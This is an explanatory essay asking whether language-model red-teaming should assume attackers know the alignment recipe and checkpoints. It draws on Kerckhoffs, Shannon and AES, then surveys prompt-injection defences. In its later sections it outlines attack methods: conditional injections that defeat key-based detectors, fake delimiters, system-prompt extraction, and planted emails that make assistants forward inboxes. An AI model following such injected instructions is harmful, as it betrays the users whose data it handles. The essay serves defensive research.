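# Kerckhoffs's principle in language-model safety testing: should red-teaming assume that attackers know the alignment recipe and checkpoints?

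## What did Kerckhoffs say, and what would it mean for testing a language model?

Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule in cryptography that a cipher must stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a small secret that the sender and receiver share and can replace. A cipher that fails once the enemy learns how it works offers only "security through obscurity". The rule dates from 1883, and most civilian cryptography now follows it. The algorithms that protect bank transfers and web traffic, for example, are public.

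Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a similar choice. They train their models to refuse harmful requests, then have people or programs attack the models to see whether the training holds. These testers have to assume something about what a real attacker knows. The attacker might see only the finished product, or might also know how the developer trained the model and on what data, and even have copies of it from partway through training. A tester who followed Kerckhoffs would assume the attacker has all of this. Whether that is sensible depends on how well the reasons for his rule apply to a very different kind of system.

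### A rule for armies with telegraphs

For centuries couriers had carried enciphered letters between a few princes, ambassadors and generals, but the telegraph ended that arrangement. *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire* (Guillot, 2013) describes the change as a move from protecting a message to protecting a whole system of communication, with many users at many levels of command. France had also just lost a war. In 1870 the Prussians besieging Paris found the telegraph cable the French had laid in the Seine, and the army in the city had no safe cipher for writing to the generals in the provinces.

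Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born teacher of German in Paris, took up the problem thirteen years later in *La cryptographie militaire*, an article in a French military journal. He wanted a cipher that an army's commanders could use with one another indefinitely, not one for a brief exchange between a few people, and he listed six requirements for it. The cipher must be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically. The method must not need to be kept secret. Correspondents must be able to share and remember the key without written notes, and change it when they like. For use in the field, the cipher must also work over the telegraph, be something one person can carry and operate, and be simple enough for a tired officer to use without a long list of rules.

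Only the second of these became famous. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) translates it as saying that a military cipher "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". In the original French, the cipher falls into enemy hands, which covers capture as well as theft. Kerckhoffs specified that he meant the secrecy of the physical part of the system (the tables, codebooks and devices that users need in order to apply it), not of the key.

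Kerckhoffs's main argument was that a system that depends on secrecy is unsafe when too many people hold it, because any engagement in which one of them takes part may expose it, even if none of them is a traitor. In his example from Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lerida. An army that feared such losses had to restrict its cipher to commanders-in-chief, and so got little use out of it. Kerckhoffs condemned the French army's code dictionary for this reason alone.

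A key is different because it is very easy to replace. One of Kerckhoffs's examples turns the word Champigny into the number 241685379 by ranking its letters in alphabetical order, and the number then determines a scrambled alphabet. Two officers can memorise the word and agree on another the next day. If the enemy captures a codebook, by contrast, the army has to compile, print and distribute a new one. Petitcolas generalises the point to any security system: every secret is a place where the system can break, so there should be few secrets and they should be easy to replace. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, remark that people who cite the second requirement often forget the clause about replacing keys in the third. That clause is important here because a secret that its owner cannot replace does not function as a key.

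Kerckhoffs wrote that the ability to change keys at will was essential, but he did not think it solved everything. Some officers of his day held that a cipher needed to resist for only three or four hours, because orders soon become outdated and the army could always change the key. He answered that a message from a besieged town to its relief force stays sensitive for much longer, and that an enemy who has worked out a key can immediately read every later message that uses it. He added that an army should not count on being able to change keys during the upheavals of a long campaign.

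In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon gave the rule a mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. He defined a cipher as a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ, together with the probability that the sender picks each one. The key is the index i of the transformation picked. The sender turns the message M into the cryptogram E = TᵢM, and the receiver, who knows i, applies the inverse. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning the entire family and all the probabilities, but not i. Secrecy therefore depends entirely on the enemy not knowing which transformation the sender picked. A cipher with only one possible key has no secrecy, because the enemy can apply its only inverse.

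Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know which system they are facing. One of his replies was that this ignorance can count as part of the key. If the enemy cannot tell which of three ciphers produced a message, that uncertainty adds at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to the key. Even a thousand equally plausible designs would add only about ten bits, and a designer can get the same protection by making the key ten binary digits longer. This argument works only if the enemy can list the candidate designs, and a novel one might not be on the list. For that case, Shannon's other reply was that assuming the enemy knows the system is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since the owner of any system must expect the enemy to find it out eventually.

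Shannon also proved that a cipher can be mathematically unbreakable even when its design is not secret, provided it has at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Kerckhoffs had accepted that this was impossible. Using that many keys is usually impractical, so nearly all ciphers in use still aim for Kerckhoffs's standard that breaking them should require more resources than any enemy has.

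Another reason for the rule is that people judge their own ciphers badly. Kerckhoffs tells of a dispatch that reached the French war ministry one Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war, while the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not have the key, so he asked a staff officer to try without it, and the officer had the plain text within a few hours. The ministry had in effect tested its cipher by accident, and the cipher had failed. Kerckhoffs therefore wanted officers to learn codebreaking. He also wanted a method that the army could teach openly in its schools, that pupils could pass on to anyone and that neighbouring countries could copy.

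Security engineers have since argued more generally that the more people examine a system, the more flaws they find while the owner can still fix them. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, report that this belief is close to a consensus in their field and rests more on shared experience than on data. Nobody can easily observe what would have happened to a secret system if its owner had opened it. Surviving public attack is usually the best available evidence that a system is strong, but it isn't proof, because open study can miss flaws. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because these flaws are mathematical, they had existed for as long as the methods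 themselves.

### How cryptographers test by the rule

If the enemy knows the design, a test has to specify what else the enemy has. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) describes three types of attack that cryptographers still distinguish. In a ciphertext-only attack, the codebreaker has only intercepted messages. In a known-plaintext attack, the codebreaker also has a substantial number of messages in both plain and enciphered form, for instance because a company enciphered a press release and later published it. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the codebreaker can submit any number of messages and see the enciphered results. In all three, the codebreaker knows the general system, since anyone who gets hold of a cipher machine can study it.

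A system that falls to the first kind of attack is worthless. Diffie and Hellman recommended testing a system against the stronger kinds before certifying it as secure. They thought these were closer to real working conditions, even though a chosen-plaintext attack would be hard to carry out in practice. Strong attacks also make testing easier, because many ciphers that are difficult to analyse from intercepted messages alone fail at once when the analyst also has plaintext. If a cipher passes, its users no longer need to keep old messages secret or worry that an opponent has planted one.

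The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the best-known product of this approach. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for a cipher to protect sensitive government data, on the condition that the winning design be public and free to use. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001) describe the selection process in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*. Teams from twelve countries submitted fifteen designs, and cryptographers around the world, including rival teams, tried to break them. NIST chose five finalists in 1999 and posted online all 136 sets of comments it received on them. It selected Rijndael, designed by two Belgian cryptographers, in October 2000 and published the standard in November 2001. By 2020, according to NIST's *AES Development*, the agency had validated more than 5,700 implementations. Replacing the design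 would mean changing all of those products and many others, whereas any user can replace a key instantly.

A user of AES keeps only the key secret. The shortest AES key is a string of 128 random bits, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker who tries them one by one will find the right one after an average of 2¹²⁷ attempts, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. At a trillion keys per second, that would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ years, several hundred million times the age of the universe. Each additional bit in the key doubles the average number of attempts needed.

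A cipher needs a large number of keys, but having them guarantees little. The puzzle cipher that swaps each letter for another has 26! keys, roughly 4 × 10²⁶ or 2⁸⁸, yet Shannon calculated that about thirty letters of intercepted English are normally enough to identify the right one. Codebreakers use the fact that some letters are more common than others instead of trying each key in turn. Most of the work in the AES competition therefore went into looking for shortcuts that avoid trying every key, and since nobody could break the full designs, analysts attacked weakened versions. Rijndael with a 128-bit key scrambles its input in ten rounds. Nechvatal and colleagues record that analysts had broken versions with six rounds, and with seven if the attacker had nearly every possible pair of input and output. When NIST chose Rijndael, it published these results, called the remaining margin "adequate",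 and gave three of the four losing finalists the better mark of "high". It also warned against relying on the number of broken rounds, because a design that attracts more scrutiny will tend to look worse by that measure.

The MIFARE Classic chip, by contrast, used a secret cipher called Crypto-1. Its maker, now called NXP, sold the chip from the 1990s for building passes and transport tickets, including London's Oyster card. In 2007 and 2008 Karsten Nohl, Henryk Plötz and others ground down a chip layer by layer, photographed the circuits under a microscope and reconstructed the cipher. A group at Radboud University in Nijmegen also worked it out, and showed how to recover a card reader's key from one or two authentication attempts, in under a second on an ordinary computer. The key had only 48 bits, so the imaginary machine that needs 5 × 10¹⁸ years for AES would find it by brute force in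 a little over two minutes. NXP went to court to block publication of the Nijmegen paper, and lost. The secrecy lasted more than ten years, which had some value, but it also kept outside experts from telling the transport companies how weak the cipher was. Nobody knows whether someone with worse intentions had already reconstructed it.

Governments still keep some ciphers secret, including ones that protect classified traffic. This can be consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, because an agency can design a cipher to remain secure if disclosed and still withhold the design as an extra obstacle. The US National Security Agency did much the same with its Skipjack cipher, which it declassified in 1998. Within about a year, outside analysts had broken a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, but not the full cipher.

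### How developers train and attack a language model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To write a reply, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training.

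Training has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At each point in the text, the training program takes the probability p that the model gave to the actual next token, computes a penalty of −log p, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the penalty. After trillions of tokens, the model continues text very well but has no settled habit of refusing anything. Asked how to make a poison, it may produce instructions, a lecture, or five more questions of the same kind, since all of these appear in its training text.

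Alignment training comes afterwards and changes the same weights. Typically the developer collects requests and the answers it wants, including polite refusals, and trains the model to imitate those answers. The model then writes several answers to each new request, people or another model score them, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some developers also train against particular attacks, for example by showing the model emails that contain planted instructions and rewarding it for carrying on with the user's task. The training recipe is the data, method, settings and order of these steps. Here, the base model is the model before a given round of alignment training, and the defended model is the model after it.

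Training can run for weeks on thousands of chips, some of which will fail, so developers regularly save a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint. They use checkpoints to restart after a crash and to compare stages of training, since the last checkpoint is not always the best. A checkpoint is an ordinary computer file. For a model with eight billion weights, at two bytes each, it takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Anyone who has the file can run it as a complete model. A series of checkpoints from alignment training therefore records the change from the base model, which will answer the question about poison, to the defended model, which mostly will not.

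Safety training doesn't always work, and attackers exploit its failures. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its safety training forbids. The user may wrap the request in a story or role-play, translate it into a rare language, or add an adversarial suffix, which is a string of apparent gibberish that a search program has tuned to make the model comply. In a prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user. For example, a person might ask an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email when one message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The injection works if the assistant forwards it. Red-teaming is the practice of testing a system by attacking it as an opponent would. Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the response the attacker wanted.

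An attack success rate depends on the attack as much as on the model. If testers run a hundred old jailbreaks and two succeed, the rate is 2 per cent, but the developer may have trained the model on those jailbreaks. An adaptive attack, which somebody designs or tunes against the particular defence under test, may succeed far more often. Repeated tries also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, or 63 per cent when p = 0.01 and k = 100. In practice tries are seldom independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may need fewer.

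Stating what the attacker has, as cryptographers do, would help in testing language models, and part of that practice carries over directly. Anyone with a chatbot account can type any text and read the reply, which is roughly the position of a codebreaker in a chosen-plaintext attack. Diffie and Hellman considered that position hard to reach in practice, but for a chatbot it is normal use. Researchers call this level of access black-box. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute how a change to the input would shift the output.

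An attacker's knowledge of the recipe is separate from their access to the model. An attacker with only a chatbot account might know exactly which data and method the developer used to teach the model to refuse, and another might have an early checkpoint without having seen the final weights. An informed attacker is one who the tester assumes knows part or all of the recipe and possibly has checkpoints. If a test report gives only a success rate and specifies black-box access, readers can't tell whether the attacker was informed.

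### Assuming that attackers know, and telling them

Discussions of AI safety often conflate two claims attributed to Kerckhoffs: that a tester should assume the attacker knows the recipe, and that the developer should publish it. Kerckhoffs believed both about ciphers, but he stated them separately. His second requirement is only that a cipher remain secure if it falls into enemy hands. Two pages later, he advises the ministry to teach the method openly. Petitcolas's definition includes only the first claim. It holds that everything but the key "should be considered public knowledge", and a designer can assume this without publishing the design.

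Either claim can hold without the other. A developer could give its own red team the full recipe and every checkpoint, then report the results without publishing any of that material, as in the Skipjack arrangement. It could also publish the recipe and all its checkpoints but test the model only with last year's jailbreaks, in which case real attackers would know more than the testers did.

The reasons for the two claims also differ. Assuming an informed attacker is a cautious way to measure risk, and its main drawback is that the test may exaggerate the danger from attackers who know less. Publishing changes what attackers know. It makes sense if the benefit of honest outsiders finding and reporting flaws outweighs the help it gives everyone else. Whether it does is disputed, and Park and Park note that AI companies have lately begun arguing for secrecy. Cryptographers don't publish everything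 immediately either. In their December 2026 statement, Anthropic and OpenAI repeat the old maxim that systems earn trust by surviving attempts to break them, but also say they are withholding their methods. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards. A cipher's design and a new way of breaking it are different kinds of information, and a training recipe could turn out to be a bit of both.

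For testing, the claim about assumptions matters first. It raises the question of whether a developer that reports a 2 per cent attack success rate should have tested its model against attackers who knew the recipe and had the checkpoints. Kerckhoffs could let the enemy have the whole machine because the enemy still lacked the key, but it is not obvious that a language model has an equivalent.

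## What could serve as the secret key in a language model's defences?

The arguments of Kerckhoffs and Shannon imply four tests for a secret key. An AES key passes all four, but none of the obvious candidates in a language model does. An AES key is small, so its owner can guard it and share it. It is random, so an attacker who knows how the owner picks keys still has to guess. It is easy to replace when a copy leaks. And keeping it secret is enough to keep the messages secure, whatever else the attacker has learned.

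| Part of the system | Small | Random | Cheap to replace | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | No | No | No |
| Training data | No | No | No | No |
| Checkpoints | No | No | No | No |
| System prompt | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Safety classifiers | No | No | Somewhat | No |
| Random seed | Yes | Yes | Yes, except in training | No |

Many developers guard the weights most closely, but weights make a poor key. Those of an eight-billion-weight model fill 16 gigabytes, a billion times the 16 bytes of an AES key. They start out random, but training fits them to the data, and replacing them means training again. Keeping them secret is also not enough to prevent attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran an automated search for prompt injections without access to the target's weights. One model proposed candidates, another graded the target's response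 to each, and the best went into the next round. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence, the search succeeded in every scenario, after a median of 13 queries. Secret weights do stop outsiders from retraining a model to remove its refusals, which is a good reason to guard them, but in that role they are more like a cipher machine than a key.

Training data makes a poor key for the same reasons. The alignment data is much smaller than the pretraining text, but outsiders can partly guess the rules it teaches, and changing it does nothing until the developer retrains the model. Checkpoints have the further problem that the developer builds the final model from them. A leaked checkpoint therefore stays informative for as long as that model is in use, whereas an old AES key reveals nothing about the next one.

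The system prompt is the text that a developer places ahead of every conversation to give the model its role and rules. It is short and the developer can change it in minutes, but it isn't random, and a reworded version has to state much the same rules. Models also disclose it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three invented credentials in the system prompts of three commercial models and had an attacking program try to extract them in rounds of ten attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took up to 300 rounds, but also revealed them all. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) had already advised defenders to assume that attackers have the entire system prompt.

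Safety classifiers are separate models, usually smaller, that screen the main model's inputs or outputs. A developer can retrain a classifier faster than the main model, but its verdicts depend on learned patterns rather than a random choice. Nasr and colleagues tested four classifiers protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their search got past each one at least 71 per cent of the time.

The random seed comes closest to being a key, but hiding it gives almost no protection. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, and a chatbot uses one to sample each token from the model's probabilities. It is a few bytes long, and the program can draw a new one for every reply. If a jailbreak works for a fraction p of all seeds, an attacker who doesn't know the seed succeeds with probability p, which is the ordinary attack success rate, and needs about 1/p attempts on average. A guess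 at a 128-bit AES key is right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, whereas p might be 0.9. Developers also use a seed in training, to set the initial weights and shuffle the data, but replacing that one means training the model again.

### A system with no key

In Shannon's terms, a cipher is a family of transformations, and the key determines which one is used. A developer that trains one model and serves it to everybody has a family with only one member. The training recipe corresponds to the cipher's design, the weights to the machine built from that design, and prompts and replies to the messages, but nothing corresponds to the key. The closest equivalent is the set of inputs that get past the training, which even the developer doesn't know. But nobody chose those inputs, so nobody can replace them at will, as they could a key, and attackers find them by trial and error.

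A cipher's key can stay secret even when its design is fully disclosed. An alignment-trained model may have no equivalent secret, so it has to withstand attackers who know everything about it. Banking software that blocks withdrawals larger than the account balance can do this because it applies the same check to every input. Alignment training makes unwanted replies less likely but doesn't rule them out, and an attacker who knows how the developer trained the model may have a better idea of which inputs are still likely to produce them.

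Kerckhoffs's principle is still relevant to systems without keys. His practical complaint was about secrets that many people hold and nobody can quickly change. A training recipe and a set of checkpoints fit that description. A developer can hide them, but if the model's safety depends on their secrecy, the developer has no quick remedy after a leak.

Whether a key could help depends on who the attacker is. A jailbreaker is a user like any other, so a key shared with users would also reach the attacker. Prompt injections come from outsiders, so a secret that outsiders lack could in principle mark which text the model should obey. Cryptographers use keys in this way to authenticate messages, as well as to hide them. Researchers who have built a secret into a model's defences have therefore worked mostly on prompt injection.

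### Random delimiters

The simplest of these defences puts a marker before and after untrusted text and tells the model to ignore any instructions in between. If the marker is fixed, an attacker who knows it can close the untrusted section early and write the rest of the injection as though it came from the developer. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended against plain delimiters. They preferred inserting a symbol throughout the untrusted text, and suggested choosing a new one at random for each request. An attacker has a 1/Nᵏ chance of guessing a marker of k characters drawn at random from a set of N, or one in 24.3 million for five characters from a set of 30.

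In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026), Dorzhiev and Liu built on a defence that picks its delimiters from a fixed pool of 84, described in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025). That pool is public and a leaked delimiter remains valid, so they generated a new pair for every request, each with 96 bits taken from a cryptographic hash of a random number and some session details. This secret is small, effectively random and easy to replace, and the chance of guessing one is about 1 in 8 × 10²⁸.

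Fresh delimiters were still not sufficient. One injection, written with digits in place of some letters and an urgent tone, succeeded in 88 of 100 trials on Llama 3.3 70B with the fixed pool and in 38 with fresh delimiters. On a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the change from 45 to 38 was too small to distinguish from chance. The attack texts were fixed, and nobody had tuned them against the new delimiters. When an input instructed the model to repeat its delimiters, it did so in all 30 trials, but a delimiter leaked this way is useless for the next request. The delimiters therefore behaved as a secret key should, but attacks could succeed without knowledge of them.

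Attackers can do without the secret because delimiters don't force the model to ignore instructions inside them. A cipher machine with the wrong key produces gibberish, but a model can follow an injection even when the delimiters are correctly placed. Nasr and colleagues ran their search against spotlighting, the Microsoft team's family of marking techniques, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks with planted instructions. The search succeeded in 99 per cent of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Spotlighting gave GPT-5 Mini some protection, lowering the success rate from 75 per cent with no defence to 47 per cent. One successful injection that they print for Gemini is an instruction to email a "security coordinator" before giving out a list of participants. It doesn't imitate a delimiter, so a random delimiter would probably not have stopped it.

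Delimiters also seem to help for reasons unrelated to secrecy. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's account of its own tests, attributes the benefit of spotlighting mainly to inserted symbols breaking up the tokens of the attack text. An attacker who knew the symbols would face the same obstacle.

The guessing odds may also be too optimistic, because they assume that an attacker must match the delimiter exactly. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that language models also accept approximate delimiters, including ones that a conventional program would reject as invalid. Across six models, fake delimiters in JSON, a common data format, worked in 31 to 43 per cent of attempts. The researchers tested familiar formats, not random strings, so it remains unknown how close a guess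 at a random delimiter would have to be.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *FATH*, tried to move the check from the model to an ordinary program. Their system makes five secret tags for each query with a keyed hash, the standard cryptographic tool for proving that a message is genuine. Two of the tags label the user's instruction and the outside text. The model may answer every instruction it finds, but it must put its answer to the user inside one secret tag, the authorised one, and anything else inside another. The program then extracts only the answer in the authorised tag. Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew everything except the tags, and reported attack success rates near zero on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. That is the best result for any of these secrets, though it comes from the designers' own tests. An attacker's obvious target is the model's choice of which answer to put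 inside the authorised tag, because the program checks only the tag.

### Hidden check questions

Another approach uses a secret to detect injections. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) send the untrusted text to a separate detector model, preceded by an instruction to repeat a random string, such as DGDSGNH, and ignore what follows. If the detector returns the string, the text is probably clean. If it doesn't, something in the text has probably diverted it. They trained the detector to be unusually easy to hijack so that injections would be more likely to divert it.

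Their assumptions closely follow Kerckhoffs's principle. The attacker has the weights of both models and the wording of the check, but not the random string, an exception they justify by citing standard practice in cryptography. Seven random capital letters give about 8 billion possible keys. In their tests the detector raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7 per cent of injections by existing attacks.

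Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, found that an attacker doesn't have to guess the key, because the detector's prompt contains both the key and the attacker's text. Their injection tells the model to repeat the secret key if the text above asks for one, and otherwise to carry out the attacker's task. The detector's prompt includes that request, so the detector returns the key and the text passes as clean. The main model's prompt doesn't include it, so the main model carries out the attacker's task.

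They explain the failure with two probabilities. Let ε₁ be the chance that the detector ignores the injection and returns the key as asked, and ε₂ the chance that it follows the injection. The detector misses a fraction ε₁ of ordinary injections. If the injection itself asks for the key, the detector misses a fraction ε₁ + ε₂, because both outcomes now return the key, and together they cover nearly everything the detector is likely to do. Training the detector to be easy to hijack lowers ε₁ but raises ε₂, which makes injections that ask for the key work better.

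In a test with 500 random keys, the injection extracted the key 94 per cent of the time on average. The detector caught as few as 1.5 per cent of the contaminated inputs for some tasks, and about half for text summarisation, the task its designers had trained it on. The main model carried out the attacker's task up to 88 per cent of the time. Choudhary and colleagues wrote the injection by hand and needed no access to weights.

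Nasr and colleagues attacked the same defence with reinforcement learning, training an attacking model to write injections that scored well. They tried to make a model detect spam when its task was to judge sentiment, and the reverse. They bypassed the detector in every case, and the model did the wrong task with over 80 per cent accuracy, about the same as with no defence. The example they print doesn't mention a key. It presents spam detection as the main task and sentiment as a clue to it, which gives the detector little to notice.

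*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a hidden question differently. It protects an agent, a model connected to tools such as email or a calendar. When planted text hijacks an agent, the agent's actions depend mostly on that text rather than on the user's request. MELON therefore runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a neutral task such as summarising the retrieved text. If both runs try to call the same tool in nearly the same way, the call probably came from the text, and MELON raises an alarm. Zhu and colleagues reported that combining MELON with an extra protective prompt cut attack success to 0.32 per cent on GPT-4o.

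The hidden element here is the neutral task, a fixed sentence that Zhu and colleagues printed in their appendix. It is therefore not random, and keeping it from attackers would be security through obscurity. Nasr and colleagues measured how much that obscurity helped. On Llama 3.3 70B, their search succeeded in 100 per cent of scenarios with no defence. Against MELON, it succeeded in 76 per cent when the attacker did not know how the defence worked, and in 95 per cent when the attacker had the paper and the code. The search had again found a conditional instruction, to ignore the text above if the task was summarising. MELON thus lowered the uninformed attacker's success rate by 24 percentage points, but knowing the design let the attacker regain 19 of them. This is one model, and such searches vary a good deal from run to run, but few experiments compare informed and uninformed attackers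 so directly.

DataSentinel's string is a proper random key, unlike MELON's sentence, but an "if" clause defeated both defences. In each case, the model that handles the secret also reads the attacker's text and may follow instructions in it, whereas a cipher machine does not follow instructions in the messages it deciphers.

### Defences that need no secret

If a model can't be trusted with a key, developers can instead put the security rule in ordinary software, where a prompt can't change it. The simplest example is an output filter that blocks any reply containing a forbidden string. Deep and colleagues compared one with other common defences in April 2026. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a system prompt containing three secrets, turned off its built-in safety filters, and tested nine configurations in more than 20,000 attacks. The attacking program, also built on Gemini, sent ten prompts a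 round for up to 500 rounds and rewrote its best attempts each time.

Every defence that relied on the model's judgement eventually leaked nearly everything. Screening the attacker's input with fixed patterns and a second model failed first, after 39 rounds. Rules against revealing credentials lasted 49 rounds, and delimiters lasted 84. Telling the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's lasted 247, and repeating the rules at the end of the prompt lasted 277. The output filter, alone or combined with all the other defences, had no recorded leak in 15,000 attacks. (The description of the test, six runs of 5,000 attacks each, implies 30,000.) With all the defences except the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none revealed a complete secret.

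The zero is less impressive than it looks because the filter and the scoring program check for the same thing. The filter blocks replies that contain strings from the system prompt, and the scoring program counts a leak only when it finds such strings in a reply, so the filter would already have blocked any leak the scorer could count. Both programs would have missed a credential spelled backwards or in code, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge, and an attacker who knew that the filter matched exact strings would try to get one. Several of the researchers also work for a company that sells this kind of testing. Their comparison is good evidence that models leak secrets under sustained pressure, but weaker evidence that filters prevent leaks. This kind of filter also needs a list of what to block, which is easy to write for passwords but not for all the ways of explaining how to make a poison.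 Their advice to keep credentials out of prompts altogether is safer, since the model then has none to reveal.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates reading untrusted text from taking actions. It uses two models, as the technology site TechSpot explains. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the emails and web pages but has no tools. An ordinary software interpreter runs the plan. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the plan might fetch the email, pass it to the quarantined model and display the result. An instruction in that email to forward the inbox can spoil the summary, but it can't add a forwarding step to the plan.

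Isolating the plan isn't enough when the plan uses untrusted data. If a user asks the assistant to send a report to the address given in an email, an attacker who controls the email can change the address without changing the plan. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its source and checks the labels against a security policy before each tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes plan isolation and data labelling as separate protections, the first against control-flow attacks and the second against data-flow attacks. Neither needs a secret. An attacker can read all the code and policies and still be unable to write to the plan, which meets Kerckhoffs's requirement for a system in enemy hands.

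Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their tests because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They added that such designs suit a limited set of tasks and make the system noticeably less useful. Papers disagree about how much less. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness on AgentDojo "comparatively modest". *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which proposes a rival system, reran CaMeL and found that its usefulness collapsed when it blocked every attack. With the policy checks off, 138 of 141 injections in one category got through on one model. Most of the protection in that category therefore came from the policies, which someone has to write correctly.

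Keeping instructions apart from data doesn't stop every attack, either. Choi and colleagues devised one that disguises the attacker's data as trusted data, for instance by faking the sender of a message, and gives no instructions. Against leading defences for agents, this attack succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time, while injected instructions succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. They conclude that a defence must also separate trusted data from untrusted data, such as a message's sender from its body. Isolation can also fail without an injection, when the user tells the agent to follow a document's instructions. In the *LLMbda Calculus* reruns, when the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the policy checks were off, the planner wrote a program that carried out whatever the file contained.

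Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern across a wider range of defences in *AutoDojo*. They adapted injections to ten defences using only reports of which attempts succeeded. Of five defences that had almost completely stopped a fixed set of attacks on GPT-4o-mini, only Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent can make, also withstood the adapted attacks. Attacks worked best when the user's request named no action and left the agent to do whatever the retrieved text called for.

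CaMeL assumes that the user is honest, so it doesn't defend against jailbreaks. To defend against those, a developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing the relevant material from its training data. In principle this survives full disclosure, because an attacker who knows exactly what the developer removed still can't extract it from the model. But dangerous knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge. Much of hacking, for example, is ordinary programming, which no developer wants to remove.

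Removing training data works better for knowledge that a model can't infer from everything else it has learned. Even then, an attacker who finds the missing material elsewhere can paste it into a prompt or, if the model's weights are public, train the model on it. Removing data does little against prompt injection, because an assistant that handles email has to know how to forward it.

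## How much can outsiders learn about a model's alignment training?

A training recipe makes a poor key, but most developers still try to keep theirs secret. For a few models, anyone can download the alignment data and a copy of the weights from each main stage of training. The companies behind the leading commercial chatbots publish neither, though parts of their recipes have become public anyway.

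### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) sorts current models by whether their developers publish the weights, the training data and the pipeline, which is the code and documentation for building the model. People can use closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini 3, only by sending text to a company's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 or DeepSeek V4, but its developer keeps the data and pipeline private. Developers of fully open models, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and Apertus from a group of Swiss public institutions, publish all three parts. Zingg and colleagues found no notable model with secret weights and public data.

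Fully open models are unusual. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable "open" releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

The table below grades what outsiders can learn about a typical model of each kind. An item is public if the developer releases it, inferable if outsiders can approximate it but can't confirm the result, and private if they have little evidence about it.

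| Item | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules of behaviour | Public for some | Inferable | Public for some |
| Training method | Inferable in outline | Inferable, partly public | Public |
| Alignment data | Mostly private | Partly inferable | Public |
| Base weights | Private | Usually public | Public |
| Final weights | Private | Public | Public |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Private | Private | Usually public for the main stages |
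| Safety classifiers | Private | Depends on who runs the model | Depends on who runs the model |

Many open-weight developers release the base model along with the finished one, so outsiders have checkpoints from before and after alignment training and lack only the ones in between. There are exceptions, such as Qwen 3 32B, whose base version Alibaba has not released (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

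The classifier row has no single grade because a company that serves a model can screen inputs and outputs with a private classifier, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without one. Some classifiers, including Meta's Llama Guard, are public.

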